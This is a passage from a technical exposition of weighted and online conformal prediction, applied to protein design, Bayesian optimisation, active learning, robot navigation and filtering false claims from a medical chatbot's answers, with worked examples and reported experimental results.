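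She can reuse the n models for every designed protein, but the guaranteed coverage falls from 1−α to 1−2α. She can fit fewer models by leaving out groups of proteins instead of single ones, as in cross-validation. K groups require only K models, but the guaranteed coverage falls further, by roughly the share of the total weight held by all but one of the proteins in a group. If all the weights were equal, four groups of 48 proteins would lower it by about another 24 percentage points.

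The table compares the methods for 192 measured proteins and 200 designed ones, with α = 0.1 and the grid of 111 candidate values from the fluorescence tests.

| Method | Models to fit | Guaranteed coverage | Proteins set aside for calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full conformal, any model | about 4.3 million | 90% | none |
| Weighted jackknife+ | 192 | 80% | none |
| Weighted cross-validation, 4 groups | 4 | about 56% if weights are equal | none |
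| Weighted split conformal | 1 | 90% | some |

In practice the weaker guarantees made little difference. Prinster and colleagues ran tests of this size on the fluorescence data, using a neural network and a random forest with λ from 0 to 3, and repeated each test 20 times. The weighted jackknife+ and the weighted split method both kept coverage at the 90% target, but their unweighted versions did not. The jackknife+ intervals were generally narrower than those of the split method, and the designed proteins had a higher average predicted fitness because the model had learned from more data. These were the models' own predictions, so they don't measure how much fitter the proteins really were. At λ = 2, weighted cross-validation stayed above 90% coverage for every number of groups from 4 to 192, with intervals about as wide as those of the full jackknife+.

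*JAWS-X* also tests fitting only K of the leave-one-out models, which preserves the 1−2α guarantee. The intervals were too wide when K was small, and often uninformative when K was below 24. A companion paper, Prinster, Saria and Liu (2023), *Efficient Approximate Predictive Inference Under Feedback Covariate Shift with Influence Functions*, avoids refitting by estimating how removing one data point would change the model. All the coverage guarantees in *JAWS-X* assume exact likelihood ratios.

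### Choosing a design algorithm

Fannjiang and colleagues recommend using their intervals to choose settings such as λ. But the coverage guarantee holds for a setting fixed in advance, and an engineer who uses the intervals to pick λ is using the same data to choose λ and to calibrate the intervals. Also, 90% coverage over all designed proteins does not imply 90% coverage among those whose intervals look promising.

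A laboratory usually needs enough of its designs to work, no matter which ones. Fannjiang and Park (2025) start from this need in *Reliable algorithm selection for machine learning-guided design*. The engineer proposes a set of configurations, each consisting of a design algorithm, its settings and a predictive model. She also chooses a success criterion, for example that at least 10% of the designs are fitter than the natural protein, or that their average fitness is at least τ. The method returns a list of configurations, possibly empty, and guarantees that, with probability at least 1−α, every configuration on the list meets the criterion.

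To test a configuration, she generates a large number of designs on the computer and averages their predicted fitness. This average may be misleading, so she corrects it with n measured proteins that she kept out of training:

estimated average fitness = average prediction for the designs + (1/n) Σ_j w(x_j) (y_j − ŷ_j),

where y_j is the measured fitness of protein j, ŷ_j is its predicted fitness and w(x_j) is its likelihood ratio between the design distribution and the distribution of the measured proteins. If the model predicts an average of 1.4 for the designs, but its predictions for the measured proteins are too high by a weighted average of 0.3, the estimate is 1.1. Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. For a criterion about the share of good designs, she replaces each fitness value in the formula by 1 if it exceeds the required level and by 0 if it doesn't.

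She then computes a p-value for the hypothesis that the configuration fails the criterion, and selects the configuration if the p-value is at most α divided by the number of configurations on the menu. This division, the Bonferroni correction, accounts for testing many configurations. With a single configuration and α = 0.1, a normal approximation requires the estimate to exceed τ by about 1.3 standard errors. With 101 configurations, it must exceed τ by about 3.1. For τ = 1, an estimate of 1.1 would then be enough with a standard error of 0.03 but not with one of 0.04. The correction lets the engineer use any selected configuration, and choose among them for other reasons, such as the variety of their designs.

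The guarantee requires known likelihood ratios for every configuration. The further a design distribution lies from the measured proteins, the more these ratios vary and the larger the standard error becomes. A configuration whose designs lie very far from those proteins may therefore be left off the list even if it would have succeeded.

Fannjiang and Park first tested the method where they could compute the ratios exactly. The task was to choose the amino acids at four positions of a protein called GB1 so that it binds strongly to an antibody, and earlier experiments had measured the binding of all 20⁴ = 160,000 variants. The menu had 101 settings of a parameter controlling how aggressive the design is. They trained the model on 5,000 proteins, used 5,000 more for the correction, and repeated the selection 500 times with α = 0.1. On their scale, the natural protein scores 0 and the average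 training protein scored −4.8. They asked for averages between 0 and 1.5.

The error rate, the share of trials in which the list contained at least one failing configuration, was below 10% for every τ. For many values of τ, the method selected at least one configuration in every trial, but it did so less and less often as τ rose above 1. Using predictions alone, with the same correction for multiple testing, gave an error rate of 100% for most values of τ, even though the model in that comparison was trained on all 10,000 proteins. A version based on conformal prediction sets had a similar guarantee to the new method but was too conservative to select anything in any of the experiments.

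The second test was to design 50-letter RNA sequences that bind to a target. The menu had 78 configurations, built from five design algorithms with various settings and three kinds of predictive model. Fannjiang and Park could not write down any algorithm's design distribution, so they estimated the ratios with a classifier trained to tell designs from measured sequences. The method's error rate now exceeded the 10% limit, but it was much lower than the error rate of predictions alone, which again reached 100% for most values of τ. When the method selected a failing configuration, the average fitness of its designs was still close to the required level.

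## Active learning and Bayesian optimisation: many rounds of choosing data

Protein engineers usually work in several rounds. In each round, they measure the proteins their model proposed, add the results to their data, retrain the model and use it to propose new proteins. Active learning and Bayesian optimisation automate this loop. Active learning picks the data points expected to improve the model most, often those with the most uncertain predictions. Bayesian optimisation searches for the input with the best outcome, such as the molecule that binds most tightly to a target, so its model only has to be good enough to find that input.

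In active learning and Bayesian optimisation, each new data point depends on all the earlier ones. The guarantee that Fannjiang and colleagues proved for protein design covers only the first round, because it requires the measured proteins to be independent draws from one distribution, and they no longer are once the first designed protein joins the data.

### Prediction sets that steer the search

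A Bayesian optimiser usually models the outcome with a Gaussian process. It uses an acquisition function to score each query, or input it could measure next. A common choice is the expected improvement, which is the query's average improvement on the best result so far, according to the model. Another, the upper confidence bound, adds a multiple of the model's uncertainty to its prediction. The optimiser measures the query with the highest score, updates the model and repeats the process.

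These ratings depend on the model's estimate of its own uncertainty, and they often lead to inputs unlike any measured so far, where that estimate is least reliable. *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (Stanton, Maddox and Wilson, 2022) therefore builds conformal prediction sets into the acquisition function. For each possible query, the method tries candidate outcomes and computes a full conformal set, much as in protein design. It spreads a probability of 1−α evenly over the outcomes inside the set, and divides the remaining α among those outside it in proportion to the model's predicted probabilities. The acquisition function averages over this new distribution. With α = 1, the method becomes ordinary Bayesian optimisation.

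Stanton and colleagues give any query with an infinite prediction set an acquisition value of zero. Under expected improvement, the optimiser therefore ranks such a query below any that has a finite set and some chance of improvement, so the choice of α limits how far the search can move from its data. They set α to 1/√n for n data points, but never below 0.05, which gives a target coverage of 68% with ten data points and 92% with 160. A query's weight can reach roughly √n times that of the average data point before its set becomes infinite, so the search can move further from its data as n grows.

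### A ratio that depends on itself

Computing the weights requires the likelihood ratio between the query distribution and the distribution of the existing data. Stanton and colleagues treat the optimiser as if it drew each query x with probability proportional to exp(a(x)), where a is the acquisition function. But a depends on the prediction sets, the sets depend on the weights, and the weights depend on the query distribution, which a determines. Setting every ratio to 1, for instance, would be correct only if the resulting acquisition function produced queries distributed like the existing data.

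They approach a solution iteratively, starting with a ratio of 1 everywhere. They take small uphill steps on the acquisition function a, adding random noise so that the steps visit inputs roughly in proportion to exp(a). They train a classifier to distinguish the visited inputs from the existing data and use its odds to compute a new ratio, which changes the acquisition function for the next steps. Averaging the classifier's parameters over time keeps the acquisition function from changing too quickly.

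Computing exact weights, as in protein design, would require 65 × 256 = 16,640 distributions for a single query with 64 data points and 256 candidate outcomes. Stanton and colleagues assume that leaving out one data point hardly changes the acquisition function, so they use one distribution for all of them. Even with this shortcut, their method took about ten times as long as ordinary Bayesian optimisation.

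To check the estimated ratio, they ran a simpler test in which they knew the true ratio. With 64 data points and a target coverage of 87.5%, using the estimate instead made little difference to coverage over 32 trials.

They then ran the full method on two standard test functions of 20 variables, with three queries per round and 25 trials. The starting data came from one randomly chosen corner of the search space. They compared the conformal sets with the credible sets of ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which contain the outcome with a stated probability if the model's assumptions are right. The credible sets had reasonable coverage on held-out points resembling the existing data, but their coverage on the queries varied widely, a problem that a check on held-out data alone would have missed. The conformal sets' coverage stayed close to the target on both, and the two methods found about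 equally good solutions.

Results in other tests were less clear. When the optimiser chose from fixed lists of drug molecules and antibodies, the conformal method again covered the queries better overall without reducing performance, but the improvement was less consistent and there were only four trials per list. When the optimiser had several objectives, the gain in coverage was small. When the model's assumptions were exactly right, the credible sets had fairly good coverage and the conformal sets did worse. Stanton and colleagues attribute this partly to errors in the estimated ratio and partly to the optimiser's data not being independent draws.

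They acknowledge that, for this second reason, the coverage guarantee does not apply to their method. An appendix suggests informally that the guarantee might apply, since the distribution of a query doesn't depend on the order of the earlier observations. But the order of the queries does matter. The first query can depend on the starting data but not on the second query, which hasn't happened yet, so swapping the two queries in the record changes the record's probability.

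### Which data point came last?

Stanton helped to close this gap two years later as a co-author of *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*. In that paper, Prinster and colleagues return to the basic argument behind weighted conformal prediction. Given a pile of undated slips, one for each data point including the new one, the chance that slip i is the new one is

P(slip i came last | the pile) = Σ f(orders in which slip i is last) / Σ f(all orders),

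where f is the joint probability density of the data in a given order. This follows from the definition of conditional probability and requires no assumption about f. With these chances as weights, the rest of the proof for covariate shift goes through unchanged and gives the usual coverage guarantee.

Three slips a, b and c are enough to recover the earlier methods. They have six possible orders, and c comes last in two of them, abc and bac. Under exchangeability all six orders have the same density f, so the chance that c came last is 2f/(6f) = 1/3. The same is true of a and b, so each slip gets equal weight, as in ordinary conformal prediction.

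Under covariate shift, the first two inputs come from an old distribution p and the last from a new distribution q. The outcomes contribute the same factor in every order, so it cancels, and

P(c came last) = 2p(a)p(b)q(c) / [2p(a)p(b)q(c) + 2p(a)q(b)p(c) + 2q(a)p(b)p(c)].

Dividing the numerator and denominator by 2p(a)p(b)p(c) gives w(c) / (w(a) + w(b) + w(c)), where w = q/p is the usual weight. Suppose a and b are ring-road deliveries and c went by the back streets. Under the florist's first plan, their weights are 0.8, 0.8 and 1.6, so c has a chance of 1/2. Letting q depend on the other two slips gives the weights for one round of protein design.

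Prinster and colleagues note that the general result is implicit in the 2019 proof by Tibshirani and colleagues, which contains the same ratio of sums before simplifying it by assuming weighted exchangeability. Later researchers mistook this assumption for a limit of the method and looked for new assumptions to replace it, but it was only needed to make the sums manageable.

### Weights for many rounds

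In multistep feedback covariate shift, the data start with n independent draws from one distribution. After that, the distribution of each new input may depend on all earlier inputs and outcomes, while the distribution of the outcome given the input stays the same. The joint density of the data is then

f(z_1, ..., z_(n+t)) = Π_j p(x_j | z_1, ..., z_(j−1)) × Π_j p(y_j | x_j),

where z_j stands for the input x_j together with its outcome y_j, and t is the number of rounds. The second product is the same in every order and cancels. Apart from the starting distribution, only the learner's own choice probabilities remain, and a program that draws its queries from an explicit formula can compute them.

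An example shows why the earlier rounds matter. Suppose the florist makes one delivery a day and predicts its arrival time with a model she fitted earlier. On Monday she tosses a coin to choose the route. From Tuesday on, she takes the back streets with probability 0.9 if no back-street delivery this week has been late, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. On Monday the van takes the back streets and is late, on Tuesday it takes the ring road, and on Wednesday it takes the back streets again, despite the probability of only 0.1. She wants 80% coverage and must decide whether Wednesday's prediction set should include an arrival even later than Monday's, which would give the largest prediction error of the three days.

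If she considers only the most recent choice, she weights each delivery by the probability that she would have chosen its route given the other two deliveries. This probability is 0.1 for each late back-street delivery, because the other late delivery would have discouraged her from choosing the back streets, and 0.9 for the ring-road delivery. The probabilities sum to 1.1, so Wednesday's delivery has 0.1/1.1, or 9%, of the weight. The other two have 91%, which is more than 80%, so she rejects the late arrival.

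The full calculation also asks how likely the earlier choices would have been.

| Order of the deliveries | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late, ring road, late | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.045 |
| Ring road, late, late | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.045 |
| Late, late, ring road | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.045 |

Each row stands for two orderings, because the late deliveries can swap places. All six orderings are therefore equally likely, and Wednesday's delivery has a third of the weight. The other two deliveries now have only 67% between them, so the late arrival stays in the set. The shorter calculation overstated the chance that the ring-road delivery came last, because the florist would have had to return to the back streets the day after a late delivery. The weights are equal only because of the numbers in this example.

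### The cost of exact weights

With 32 starting points and five rounds, there are 37 data points and about 10⁴³ possible orders. The order of the starting points doesn't matter. If the model also ignores the order of its training data, we only need to consider which points could have filled the last five places, and in what order. That leaves 37 × 36 × 35 × 34 × 33, or about 52 million cases, and every further round multiplies the number.

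Prinster and colleagues therefore keep only the factors from the d most recent rounds, where d is the estimation depth. At depth 2, the weight of slip i is proportional to

p(x_i | all other slips) × Σ_(j≠i) p(x_j | all slips except i and j).

This requires 37 × 36 = 1,332 cases for the same data. Depth 1 gives the weights for a single round of feedback, which misled the florist. Depth 2 is exact in her case because she has made only two choices since the coin toss, which favoured neither route.

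With 16 initial calibration points, the measured computing time was about a millionth of a second at depth 1, 1.6 milliseconds at depth 3, 0.66 seconds at depth 5 and 14 seconds at depth 6. Between depths 3 and 6, each extra level multiplied the time by about 20. At that rate, depth 8 would take well over an hour.

The theorem guarantees coverage only for exact weights. Increasing the depth brings the weights closer to the exact ones, but at a fixed depth the evidence for coverage comes from experiments. In the florist's example, ignoring a single round moves a weight from 33% to 9%.

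Full conformal prediction also needs a separate model for each of these hypothetical histories and each candidate outcome. Ridge regression avoids refitting for each outcome, as it did in protein design. The split version trains one model per round and randomly assigns each new data point to the training or calibration set.

### Tests over five to seventy rounds

Prinster and colleagues tested both versions with a target coverage of 90%. The learner drew each query with probability proportional to exp(λ × u), where u was the predicted fitness in protein design and the model's uncertainty in active learning.

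| | Protein design, ridge regression | Protein design, neural network | Active learning, Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | full | split | split |
| Starting data | 32 | 32 training, 32 calibration | 64 training, 16 calibration |
| λ | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| Rounds | 5 | 10 | 70 |
| Depth of the multistep method | 2 | 2 to 4 | 3 |
| Repetitions | 1,000 | 500 | 350 |

The protein data were the red and blue fluorescence measurements that Fannjiang and colleagues had used. With ridge regression, the multistep method kept its average coverage above the target in all five rounds for both colours, but ordinary conformal prediction and one-round weights did not. With one-round weights, coverage fell below the target only in rounds two to four. The multistep intervals were wider than the one-round intervals in those rounds and about as wide in rounds one and five.

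With the neural network, depths 3 and 4 kept coverage at the target for all ten rounds. Their results were nearly the same, which suggests that the oldest rounds added little here. Larger values of λ widened the differences between depths. More starting data tended to lower the coverage of the simpler methods. Prinster and colleagues suggest that a better-trained model may propose more extreme sequences, which would increase the shift.

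The active-learning test used four public data sets, covering wing noise, crime in American communities, medical spending and blog posts. They ranged in size from 1,503 wing-noise measurements with five inputs to 60,021 blog posts with 281 inputs. The multistep method kept its coverage at the target on all four over the 70 rounds, and its intervals narrowed as data accumulated. Ordinary and one-round weights lost coverage, as did adaptive conformal inference, an online method that adjusts its intervals after each hit or miss. Making adaptive conformal inference react more strongly tended to lower its coverage further on the wing-noise data, though that test ran for only 25 rounds.

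These results support using a small depth when the learner draws its queries at random with probabilities given by a known formula. In all the tests, the experimenters knew the choice probabilities exactly and the outcomes followed a fixed rule, so the tests provide little evidence about cases where the probabilities are estimated or the environment changes.

### Keeping the intervals finite

In the protein tests, the split methods occasionally produced infinite intervals when a new query took more than 10% of the total weight. Prinster and colleagues tried to prevent this by restricting the learner. They capped exp(λ × u) at B, choosing the largest B that kept a new query's share of the weight, calculated at depth 1, below α.

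If every calibration point has a weight of 1, the condition is B/(n + B) < α. With 16 calibration points and α = 0.1, the learner can favour a query over a typical calibration point only by a factor B below 1.78. With 51 calibration points, roughly the number after 70 rounds, the limit rises to 5.67. The learner therefore has to limit its exploration at first, but can explore more as calibration data accumulate.

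In the four active-learning tests, the cap removed all infinite intervals without lowering coverage below the target. The model's error sometimes fell more slowly at first, but on most of the data sets it ended up about as low as without the cap. However, the cap depends on the calibration points, so exact weights would have to account for how the cap would have differed if the data had arrived in another order.

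### Does it work for "any data distribution"?

The theorem holds for any data with a joint density, but a user must know enough about that density to compute the weights. An active learner can compute them because it chooses its own inputs and the unknown distribution of outcomes cancels. If the council lays speed humps on the back streets halfway through the florist's records, the outcome factors no longer cancel. She would then need to know how probable each arrival time was before and after the change, and with that knowledge she would have little need for conformal prediction.

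Even exact weights can give useless prediction sets. If a Bayesian optimiser always measures the single best-rated input out of millions, the observed order of the data is almost certainly the only one its rule could have produced. The new point, which came last, therefore gets all the weight, and its prediction set contains every possible outcome. The theorem allows this, since coverage is 100%. Drawing queries at random avoids the problem because several orders remain plausible, but as λ grows the learner comes closer to always choosing the best-rated input.

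The guarantee is also an average over complete runs, including the starting data and every choice the learner might have made. With 90% coverage in each of 70 rounds, the expected number of misses is at most seven. A single run can have many more, since an unlucky start affects all the later choices.

Nair and Janson (2023), in *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data*, work on the same sums in a similar setting, where the distribution of outcomes given inputs stays fixed. For discrete data they use a Monte Carlo algorithm, which uses random sampling instead of an exhaustive calculation. This addresses the amount of computation, but users still have to obtain the choice probabilities.

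Barber and Tibshirani (2025), in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, describe conformal methods as revealing part of the information in the data and positing a distribution for the data given that part. In the argument above, the revealed part is the pile of slips, and the distribution gives the chance of each order. Their framework also allows approximate distributions, so it shows that estimating the choice probabilities or leaving out earlier rounds introduces error in the chances assigned to the orders, not in the pile itself.

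The 2024 theorem is still difficult to apply to the method of Stanton and colleagues, because their optimiser has no explicit formula for its choice probabilities and uses the prediction sets themselves to select its queries. Prinster and colleagues point out in *Conformal Policy Control* that the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover this "prescriptive" use of prediction sets.

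## Robot navigation: adjusting caution after each loss

A robot crossing a university square has to predict where the people around it will walk in the next few seconds. Its predictions may be good while students stroll between buildings but poor when a lecture ends and hundreds hurry out at once. To use weighted conformal prediction, the robot would have to calculate how much more likely each situation has become, which it can't do for a crowd.

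The robot soon finds out whether each prediction was right. Online conformal methods rely on this feedback alone and need no likelihood ratios. They make the robot more cautious after a loss and slightly less cautious after a step without one.

### Wider sets after each miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, apply this idea to prediction sets. At each step, their method looks up the conformal threshold for a working miss rate α_t instead of the target α. Once the outcome is known, it sets

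α_(t+1) = α_t + η(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the set missed the outcome and 0 if it didn't, and η is the step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which widens the next set, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss.

The working rate can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1. If it falls below 0, the set contains every possible outcome and can't miss, so the rate rises again, and if it goes above 1, the set is empty and the rate falls. Adding up the updates over T steps shows that the number of misses is αT + (α_1 − α_(T+1))/η. If the working rate starts at 0.1, it can fall by at most 0.105, so there are at most 0.105/0.005 = 21 misses more than the target allows. The total is therefore at most 121 in 1,000 steps and 1,021 in 10,000, however the data are generated.

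Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of twelve stocks, with a target coverage of 90%. At each step, they refitted a standard forecasting model to the previous 1,250 trading days. They plotted four stocks for which a fixed miss rate had clearly failed. One was the mortgage company Fannie Mae, whose volatility in the 2008 financial crisis fell outside the fixed-rate sets. On these four stocks, the adaptive method's coverage over two-year windows varied no more than it would if misses occurred at random 10% of the time.

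With a larger step size, the sets adapt faster to a change but swing between too wide and too narrow. The best step size depends on how fast the data are changing, which users seldom know.

In *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings*, Feldman, Ringel and colleagues (2022) extend the update to any bounded loss that is below the target when the set contains everything and above it when the set is empty. In one of their tests, a neural network estimated the distance to every point in a road scene from a colour image, and the loss was the share of pixels whose true distance fell outside the predicted intervals. With a target of 20%, the intervals covered 80.00% of pixels on average over 2,000 images. Their average length was 18 metres, so they would often have been of little use to a driver.

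### Adjusting the decision instead of the set

A robot that plans its path around prediction sets has to avoid the sets of everyone nearby. If it mispredicts one person on the far side of the square, all the sets grow and may block its way, even though that person was never going to cross its path. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, leave out the sets and adjust the robot's behaviour directly. Their update is

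λ_(t+1) = λ_t + η(α − ℓ_t),

where λ_t determines how boldly the robot acts at step t, and ℓ_t is the resulting loss, between 0 and 1. When the decision is a prediction set and the loss is a miss, this reduces to adaptive conformal inference.

Suppose the target is 0.1, the step size is 0.5, and the loss is 1 whenever the robot comes within a metre of someone and 0 otherwise. Each violation then changes λ by 0.5 × (0.1 − 1) = −0.45, towards caution, and each safe step moves it back by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

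The bound again comes from adding up the updates. After T steps,

λ_(T+1) = λ_1 + η(αT − total loss),

and therefore

average loss = α + (λ_1 − λ_(T+1)) / (ηT).

The last term vanishes as T grows, as long as λ doesn't keep falling. To rule that out, Lekeufack and colleagues assume that the robot's decisions are "eventually safe". This means that there is a setting λ_safe and a number of steps K such that, if λ stays at or below λ_safe for K steps, the average loss over those steps is no higher than the target, whatever the people around the robot do. K can be greater than 1 because a moving robot may need several steps to get out of someone's way.

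Under this condition, λ can never fall below λ_safe − Kη. It changes by at most η per step, so it would have to spend K steps below λ_safe to get there. But the average loss over those K steps would be at or below the target, so λ would end them no lower than it began. The average loss after T steps is therefore at most

α + ((λ_1 − λ_safe)/η + K) / T.

If λ starts at 1 in the example, and the robot is safe at every step where λ is 0 or less, the bound on the average loss over T steps is 0.1 + 3/T. This is 0.2 over 30 steps and 0.11 over 300. At worst, the robot violates the limit in each of the first three steps, which takes λ from 1 to 0.55, 0.10 and −0.35. By assumption, it is then safe for the next eight steps, which bring λ back above 0.

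### Tests on a campus, a conveyor belt and a stock market

Lekeufack and colleagues first placed a simulated robot in an overhead video of pedestrians on a university campus, taken from the Stanford Drone Dataset. The robot always had the same start and goal. At each step, a forecasting model predicted the pedestrians' paths, and the robot chose a path that balanced its distance from the goal against its distance from the nearest predicted pedestrian. λ was the weight on the distance from the pedestrian, so a larger λ meant more caution in this test, the reverse of the convention above. The loss fell as the robot got farther from the nearest real pedestrian, and the target was to keep that distance at two metres or more on average.

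They compared the method with a planner that ignored pedestrians, one with a fixed high level of caution, and one that kept the robot outside prediction sets calibrated by adaptive conformal inference.

| Planner | Step size | Time to goal | Collision | Closest distance | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores pedestrians | none | 8.6 s | yes | 0.16 m | 4.1 m |
| Adaptive prediction sets | 0.1 | 24.7 s | yes | 0.79 m | 4.8 m |
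| Adjusts λ directly | 50 | 20.0 s | yes | 0.61 m | 3.3 m |
| Adjusts λ directly | 100 | 17.4 s | no | 1.14 m | 3.8 m |
| Adjusts λ directly | 1,000 | 16.2 s | no | 1.27 m | 3.6 m |
| Fixed high caution | none | never | no | 2.27 m | 6.3 m |

The planner with prediction sets collided at all three step sizes tried. Sometimes its sets grew too slowly for the robot to swerve. At other times they grew so large that they left no path, and pedestrians walked into the stationary robot. Adjusting λ directly got the robot to its goal about 30% sooner, and without a collision if the step size was at least 100.

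This success came from how fast λ reacted when someone came close, not from the bound. The bound concerns only the average distance, which was well above the two-metre target for every planner, including the one that ignored pedestrians, so meeting the target wasn't enough to prevent collisions. The test used a single video, and the recorded pedestrians couldn't react to the robot.

The target was harder to meet in the second test, in which a robot picked items off a conveyor belt and λ was the belt's speed, from 0 to 1. A faster belt brought more items but made each grasp more likely to fail. The failure rate was 20% at full speed, and meeting the 5% target required a speed of about 0.25. The method wasn't given the failure rate at each speed, but over 1,000 simulations of 2,000 steps it kept the average failure rate within the target and did as well as a robot given the right speed in advance.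 Two standard learning algorithms exceeded the target failure rate. One was designed to maximise successful grasps, and the other was designed to minimise failures but learned too slowly.

The third test simulated a program that traded a stock every hour for five years, with a limit of 25% a year on the sum of its losing trades. It bought or sold short only when an interval around the predicted return excluded zero, and λ set the width of the interval. Over 100 simulations, the method stayed within the limit whether the predictions were slightly informative or slightly misleading. With informative predictions, only a strategy that acted on every prediction earned more, and it exceeded the limit. Adaptive conformal inference with 90% coverage lost far less than the limit allowed, but it also missed much of the possible gain. With misleading predictions, the method did not earn the best return,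 as the theory gives no guarantee about profit.

### Unsafe experiments and collision constraints

Bayesian optimisation can also do harm while it searches, for example when each query is a molecule tested on patients. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) limits the share of unsafe queries. An earlier method, SafeOpt, aims for none, but its guarantee depends on a correct bound on the complexity of the unknown safety function. The newer method instead needs at least one query known to be safe. It widens the model's safety margin after an unsafe query and narrows it after a safe one, and if too many unsafe queries accumulate, it returns to queries known to be safe. Because the number of queries is fixed in advance, the method can offset the extra term in the bound on the unsafe share by aiming lower. For a limit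 of 30% over 50 queries, with a step size of 2 and a running count that starts at zero, it aims for 27.6%. The limit then holds in every run if the safety measurements are exact. If they are noisy, the method counts borderline results as unsafe, and the limit holds with a chosen probability, provided the user can bound the noise. In a simulation with a deliberately wrong model, the method's unsafe share stayed below 30% throughout, while SafeOpt's exceeded 30% early on. When the model and the complexity bound were correct, SafeOpt made no unsafe queries.

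*Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors, Conformal Decision Policies* (Huriot and Sibai, 2024) adds λ to a control barrier function, a constraint on a robot's motion that prevents collisions if the robot always satisfies it. The constraint depends on how other agents are moving, which the robot can only predict. The loss measures how much looser the predicted constraint was than the true one, and can be negative if it was stricter. On one scene from the drone dataset, Huriot and Sibai tried targets of −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4, and the average loss always came within 0.014 of the target. Collisions did not rise steadily with the target. The robot was in collision for 4 frames of the video at a target of 0, 18 at 0.4 and none at the other three targets, compared with 14 when λ stayed at zero. Even with perfect predictions and no adjustment, it was in collision for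 13 frames, because it didn't follow its planned speed exactly. Huriot and Sibai state that their method does not guarantee collision avoidance.

### What the average leaves open

The bound on average loss holds for any sequence of events, including the effects of the robot's actions and people's reactions to them. It also holds in every run, whereas the guarantee for active learning with multistep weights is an average over runs. But it doesn't limit the loss at any particular step, so a robot with a target of 10% could do all its harm in the few minutes when the square is full.

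The method can also allow many violations in a row after a long safe period. In the example with a step size of 0.5, 200 safe steps on an empty square would raise λ from 1 to 11. If a crowd then arrived, the robot could violate the limit 25 times in a row before λ fell below 0, and its average loss over the 225 steps would still be only 11%. A designer can prevent this by capping λ at 1. The bound still holds with the cap, and the robot can violate the limit at most three times in a row.

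The guarantee for adaptive conformal inference is also weak over short runs. With a step size of 0.005 and a target miss rate of 10%, it allows 28 misses in 70 rounds, so the method's loss of coverage in the active-learning tests doesn't contradict the guarantee.

Later methods try to control errors over shorter periods. Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, adjust the step size as the data arrive and limit regret, the extra loss compared with the best choice in hindsight, over every time window of a given length. Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, limit regret over windows of all lengths at once. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) identifies another cause of delay.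 The calibration errors come from old predictions that may no longer fit the current data. These methods react faster, but they can still respond only after some errors have occurred.

All of these methods also need to observe the loss. If the robot's sensors overlook a near miss, the update treats the step as safe and makes the robot less cautious. If the loss counts only collisions, the robot has to hit someone before it becomes more cautious, while a loss that grows as people come closer can make it more cautious before a collision.

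The condition that a cautious setting eventually yields low loss can also fail. In the drone test, for example, pedestrians walked into a robot that was standing still. If the robot has no safe option, not even stopping, λ can keep falling while the losses continue.

### When one violation is too many

A limit on average loss suits frequent decisions where each failure does little harm and the harms add up, such as dropped items on a conveyor belt, disappointing film recommendations or missed delivery windows. A factory manager can plan for 5% of grasps to fail and cares little which ones do.

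Adjusting caution after each loss doesn't suit failures that nobody can undo. A robot that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour, so even a target of 0.1% allows 36 steps with a violation, in addition to those at the start. With a target of zero, λ in the example would fall by 0.5 at each violation and never rise, so the robot could still commit two violations before reaching the safe setting at 0. To avoid both, it would have to start at the safe setting and stay there. The most cautious planner in the drone test did this and never reached its goal.

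If even the first violation matters, the robot's designers have to assess the risk before the robot acts, using data from a policy known to be safe. Prinster and colleagues take this approach in conformal policy control, which limits the expected loss from the first deployment onward. The expected loss can stay below the limit even when a few runs go very badly, so *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) aims to keep the risk within the limit with high probability.

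## Medical question answering: controlling losses other than missed coverage

A clinic whose chatbot answers patients' questions would rather set the chatbot's level of caution beforehand than adjust it after mistakes, as the robot in the crowd does. It can do so using answers that somebody has already checked. One way to make the chatbot more cautious is to remove doubtful claims from its answers. A program splits each answer into claims, gives each claim a confidence score between 0 and 1, and deletes those that score below a threshold τ. Raising τ removes more false claims, but also more true ones.

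Ordinary conformal prediction can limit the probability that an edited answer contains any false claim, as Mohri and Hashimoto did in 2024. However, this guarantee treats a long answer with one minor error the same as an answer that is wrong throughout. The clinic may prefer a loss that measures how much of an answer is wrong.

### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2024) extends conformal prediction to such losses. The method requires a loss between 0 and a known maximum B. The loss must also be monotone, meaning that it never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. The clinic could define its loss as the number of false claims left in the edited answer divided by the number of claims in the original answer. Deleting a claim never raises this loss, and B = 1.

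The clinic has n checked answers and writes L_i(τ) for the loss of answer i at threshold τ. It picks the smallest τ for which

(L_1(τ) + ... + L_n(τ) + B) / (n+1) ≤ α.

With 19 checked answers and α = 0.1, the total loss can be at most 20 × 0.1 − 1 = 1. If the total is 2.4 at a threshold of 0.5, 1.5 at 0.6 and 0.9 at 0.7, the clinic uses 0.7. Without the added B, it would have used 0.6, where the average loss on the 19 answers is only 7.9%.

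The added B stands for the loss on the next patient's answer, which nobody has checked yet, so the method uses the largest possible loss. With fewer than nine checked answers, this term alone exceeds the limit, and the clinic has to use a threshold that deletes everything. With thousands of checked answers, the term has little effect.

Prinster and colleagues prove the guarantee in two steps. The first considers an oracle that also knows the new answer's loss and picks the smallest threshold at which the average loss of all 20 answers is at most α. This threshold depends on the 20 answers but not on which of them is the new one. If the answers are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the new one, so the new answer's expected loss at the oracle's threshold is the average loss of the 20 answers, which is at most α.

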